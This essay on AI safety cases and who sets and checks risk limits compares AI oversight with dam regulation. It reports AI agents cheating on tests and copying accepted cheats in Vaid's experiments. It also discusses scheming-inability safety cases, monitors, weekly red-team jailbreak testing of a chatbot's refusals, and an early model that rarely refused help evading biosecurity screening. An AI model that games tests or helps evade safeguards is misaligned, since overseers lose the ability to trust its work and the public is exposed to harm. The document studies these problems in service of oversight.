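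A safety case also needs to state when it stops applying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, recommends specifying the model version, the setting in which people use it and the level of ability beyond which the case no longer holds. It also recommends listing events that require a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in ability or news of a new threat. Without these details, according to the review, even a well-made case "degrades silently". The review further recommends a clear description of the system, including its tools and surroundings. Long's doubts about where to draw a system's boundary apply here, because people must agree on what belongs to a system before they can tell whether it has changed.

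Vaid's results suggest operating conditions that a developer could require for a team of agents: no agent's work counts as accepted until it has passed hidden tests, and warnings from honest agents reach the team before the work is accepted. When Vaid posted a warning about a cheat that had not yet been marked as accepted, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% did. Announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A monitor that raises an alarm only after agents have started copying one another may therefore be too late.

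An expiry date on a safety case protects against changes that nobody noticed. A developer could have the case expire after six months or when it releases a new version of the system, whichever comes first, so that someone has to check the whole argument even if no indicator has triggered an alarm.

Safety margins help with errors and surprises between reviews. Reclamation wants the risk of a new dam to be comfortably below the limit line under a variety of conditions. The chatbot company's safety case had no such margin.

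### An indicator that voids a claim

One claim in the chatbot company's case is that its refusals fail against at most 5% of the attackers who get past the identity checks. Buhl and colleagues recommend tracking this kind of figure after release to check whether the real rate matches the claimed one. Suppose the failure rate was about 2% in the company's own tests. Every week, its red team now makes 200 new attempts to get past the refusals, using the latest published jailbreaks. The company specified in advance, in the safety case, that the claim becomes void if 10 or more of these attempts succeed.

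| True failure rate | Expected successes in 200 attempts | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 10 | 55% |
| 10% | 20 | 99.6% |

If the true rate stays at 2%, the company can expect a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the rate rises to 10%, it will almost certainly find out in the next weekly test. These figures assume the attempts are independent.

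Someone publishes a new jailbreak, and 23 of that week's attempts succeed. The measured failure rate is 11.5%, which would put the total risk at about 0.0002 successful gas attacks a year, twice the limit. The claim about refusals is void, and so is the company's overall claim that the chatbot is safe enough. Within a day, the company restricts detailed chemistry answers to chemists whose identity and employer it has checked. The safety case already specifies what happens after an alarm, so the company doesn't first debate whether the jailbreak is serious. To restore normal access, the company must repair the refusals and then make 93 new attempts with no more than one success.

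The company also has to decide how often to run the test. If a jailbreak defeats the refusals every time, the risk is 0.0016 attacks a year for as long as the jailbreak works. With weekly tests and one day to respond, it works for at most 8 days and adds at most 0.000035 expected attacks. With tests every three months, it could work for 92 days and add 0.0004 expected attacks, four times the limit for the whole year.

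The safety margin determines how many such weeks the company can have in a year without exceeding the risk limit. If refusals normally fail 2% of the time and the other figures in the case are right, the real risk is about 0.00005 attacks a year, half the limit. One bad week would still keep the year's total below the limit, but two would push it over.

All this assumes that attackers spread their attempts evenly over the year, but they may wait for a good jailbreak. Even if only 2 of the year's 20 groups acted during the 8 days, they would add 0.00016 expected attacks, more than the entire yearly limit. The company could test daily, but it would still need a day to respond. A safeguard that doesn't depend on the refusals, such as the check on chemical sales suggested earlier, would be better protection.

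## Who sets the limit and who checks the case

In the example, the chatbot company chose the risk limit, wrote the safety case, ran the weekly test and decided what to do after an alarm. The people a gas attack would kill had no part in any of this. Better estimates would show how large the risk is, but not whether the company has the right to impose it on strangers.

### A judgment about what others must bear

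In FERC's scheme for dams, engineers first estimate a risk and then evaluate it, and value judgments enter at the second step. FERC's glossary defines an acceptable risk as one that everyone who might be affected is prepared to accept. Hardly any dam could meet that definition, because one objector downstream would rule it out. Whoever sets a risk limit therefore imposes a risk on some people who never agreed to it.

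The glossary also defines two aims that can conflict. Equity requires owners to bring every risk above the limit down below it, except in extraordinary circumstances. Efficiency requires them to spend money where it does the most good. Suppose an agency can afford only one repair. A remote dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year and would kill five people, and repairing it would prevent 0.004 expected deaths a year. A dam above a city has just under a 1 in a million chance of failing each year but would kill 10,000 people, and spending the same money there would prevent 0.008 expected deaths a year. Efficiency favours repairing the city dam, but equity favours repairing the remote one because its risk is ten times the limit.

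No calculation can settle that choice, so it matters who makes it and whether the people affected accept their authority. In 2016 FERC preferred to use risk analysis to supplement rather than replace its traditional engineering standards, partly because limits on risk to life still needed wider acceptance in the community.

### Who oversees the dams

The Bureau of Reclamation owns its dams and writes its own guidelines. A technical team proposes each decision and senior officials accept it. The guidelines' stated purpose is to make decisions transparent and to protect people consistently across all its dams. Reclamation makes no claim in them about what level of risk society is, or should be, willing to accept. Review boards and other independent reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a proposal, but they do not choose the limit. But Reclamation is a public agency that answers to Congress,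 which ordered the outside review by France and colleagues.

The owner of a dam regulated by FERC is legally responsible for the dam and for the consequences if it fails. The owner sets its own policy on tolerable risk, but must take account of FERC's guidelines, the law and the legitimate interests of society. Both the owner and FERC assess the risk, and the owner has a duty to tell the community about it.

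For larger or more hazardous dams, Part 12D of FERC's regulations also requires an inspection by an independent consultant, normally every five years. The consultant can't be a recent employee of the owner, and FERC must approve the choice. The Oroville reviews were done under this system, and the reviewers misjudged the rock despite their formal independence.

An AI developer that sets its own risk limit is in roughly Reclamation's position, except that it answers mainly to its investors.

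### Who could set a limit for AI

Developers know their systems best and can revise a limit quickly when the evidence changes. But a developer collects the revenue from a risky model while other people bear most of the harm, which is the main argument against letting the industry define its own acceptance criteria. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly set these criteria in older industries.

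Legal liability corrects this only partly. If an epidemic killed a million people and each death counted as a loss of $10 million, the total loss would be $10 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of that, so a safeguard against the epidemic would be worth at most a tenth as much to the company as to the public. Insurance would not protect the public directly either. FERC points out that when a dam owner transfers a risk to someone else, the people downstream are in as much danger as before.

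A regulator could apply one limit to every company and learn from all their incidents. In June 2026 Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on the agency that oversees American aviation. But a regulator would depend on the companies for much of its information, and unelected officials would decide how many deaths to tolerate.

Legislators have a better claim to make that decision, because voters can remove them. But they are slow, and few would want to vote for an acceptable number of deaths. A model's risks also cross borders. Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so a limit set by Congress would mostly affect people who can't vote in US elections.

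A standards body can bring together specialists from several countries and update its figures without new legislation. Australia's dam limits came from a professional committee, and Victoria and New South Wales later built many of the committee's ideas into their regulations. Standards bodies are well suited to setting methods, such as how to count deaths or test a safeguard. They are less suited to setting the limit itself, because expertise in testing doesn't give anyone special authority over how much danger others should bear, and many AI experts work for AI companies.

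A government could instead ask a few hundred randomly chosen residents to hear evidence and recommend a limit. This would come closest to consulting the people at risk, but their answer might depend on how the risk is worded. A chance of 1 in 10 million a year is the same as 1 in 100,000 over a century, though the second sounds much worse.

In Britain, Parliament and the courts established the ALARP duty, HSE published the figures for tolerable risk, and operators have to make the safety case. A similar division of work would suit AI better than giving the whole job to one body. Citizens' panels could advise the legislature on which harms matter most, and a standards body could supply the methods.

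### What the rules require in December 2026

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assesses California's SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, but the developer chooses them. A company with lax thresholds could therefore comply by disclosing them and sticking to them.

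Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies then check the companies' claims about those precautions. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy. California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a critical first step. They think the state still needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

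President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary federal accord on 29 September. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

The accord had no dates until early December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same day, each will form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. The companies are due to write their own minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent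 board committee meet to review compliance by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. There is no deadline for completing the audits.

Amodei wants legislation that goes further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports the details of his November proposals:

- Companies would assess the risk each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
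- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was "unacceptable", after a defined administrative process.
- Evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already begun working with some.
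- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could work on its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei argues for binding rules because one unsafe company can endanger everyone, even if most companies behave safely. He adds, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law, and that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. The Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

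| | Legal force | Numeric limit on risk | Duty to argue that the risk is low enough | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | State law | No | No | Yes |
| White House accord | None | No | No, though auditors and boards will review the companies' controls | None among the dated commitments |
| Amodei's proposals | None yet | No | Partly, through risk assessments and the power to block | Yes, for serious incidents |

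Of the rules already in use, the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a reasoned argument, because its signatories must justify the limit they set on acceptable risk.

The wording of a government's power to block AI models affects who bears the burden of proof. If the government may block a model only when it presents an unacceptable risk, officials may have to prove the danger. In June, Amodei wrote that authorities should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which would put more of the burden on the developer. When the plausible range of risk includes the limit, as it often will, the first rule would allow the model and the second would block it.

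### Who chooses the reviewer

If a company can pick its auditor, it may look for a lenient one. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. If a company could approach them in turn until one approved, its chance of success would be:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

If a company could keep trying auditors until one approved its safety case, an auditor that is right 80% of the time would offer very little protection. Companies could not always do this, but an auditor that hopes for another contract also has a reason to agree with the company.

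Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommends duties for frontier developers, including outside evaluation. According to the news site The Decoder, the evaluator would have no financial ties to the company, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping". Under the White House accord, the companies hire the evaluators. FERC's approach is in between, because the owner proposes a consultant and the regulator can reject the choice.

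There may be few qualified people to assign. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. The same few experts are moving between the companies, the state and the groups that assess both, though this doesn't show that the report was biased.

An outside check can still work when the question is narrow. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biological safety assessment that lasted less than three weeks. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. With the external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in a second line of defence.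 OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the same test set, although this is weaker evidence of a repair than passing a new set would have been. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

### Can reviewers tell a good case from a bad one?

SecureBio could count refusals, but someone reviewing a whole safety case also has to judge whether the tests were the right ones and whether anything is missing from the argument. There seems to be no good measurement of how well reviewers make these judgments for AI safety cases, and the closest evidence is about research proposals.

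*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 short proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, spending about six minutes on each. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

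Other researchers would have preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. On the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 chose it 69% of the time. It did worse when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models in those cases give too much weight to how well each proposal answers the question.

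The human figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it applies to pairs chosen for being clear. Before discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all their judgments was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only in comparisons where a researcher was strongly confident, which were fewer than one in five.

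If one proposal in each pair really was better, and each researcher independently picked it with probability *a*, two researchers would agree with probability:

a² + (1 − a)²

For this to equal 53%, *a* has to be about 0.62, so each researcher would be right about 62% of the time and a majority of three would be right about 68% of the time. If the researchers shared misconceptions, their true accuracy would be lower.

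Baig and colleagues also examined why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, which more time could fix. In 23% they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Reviewers of a safety case could easily disagree for the same reasons.

These results don't measure how well anyone judges safety cases. The researchers compared two research proposals, which describe work that somebody might do, but a safety case reviewer has to decide whether a single case is good enough to prove a claim about a particular system. The reviewer would have weeks instead of minutes and could demand more evidence, but would also be reading a document written to persuade them by a company with a great deal of money at stake. The labels in the study record which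 proposals experts preferred, and nobody knows which would have led to better research.

The models' results are a reason not to hand the reviewing to AI yet, though doing so will be tempting when companies release new versions every few weeks. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Instructions also affect the results. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise unsound research proposals, an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, caught 5.4% of the weak proposals and approved all the strong ones. With more aggressive instructions, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but approved only 74.4% of the strong ones. A reviewer that missed as many weak cases as Llama did with the first instructions would approve systems that aren't safe, as Westover fears.

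Regulators could test reviewers by planting known flaws in realistic safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find. If a panel found all 59 of 59 planted flaws, that would show, with 95% confidence, that it misses at most 5% of flaws like those, though it might still miss kinds of flaws that nobody thought to plant.
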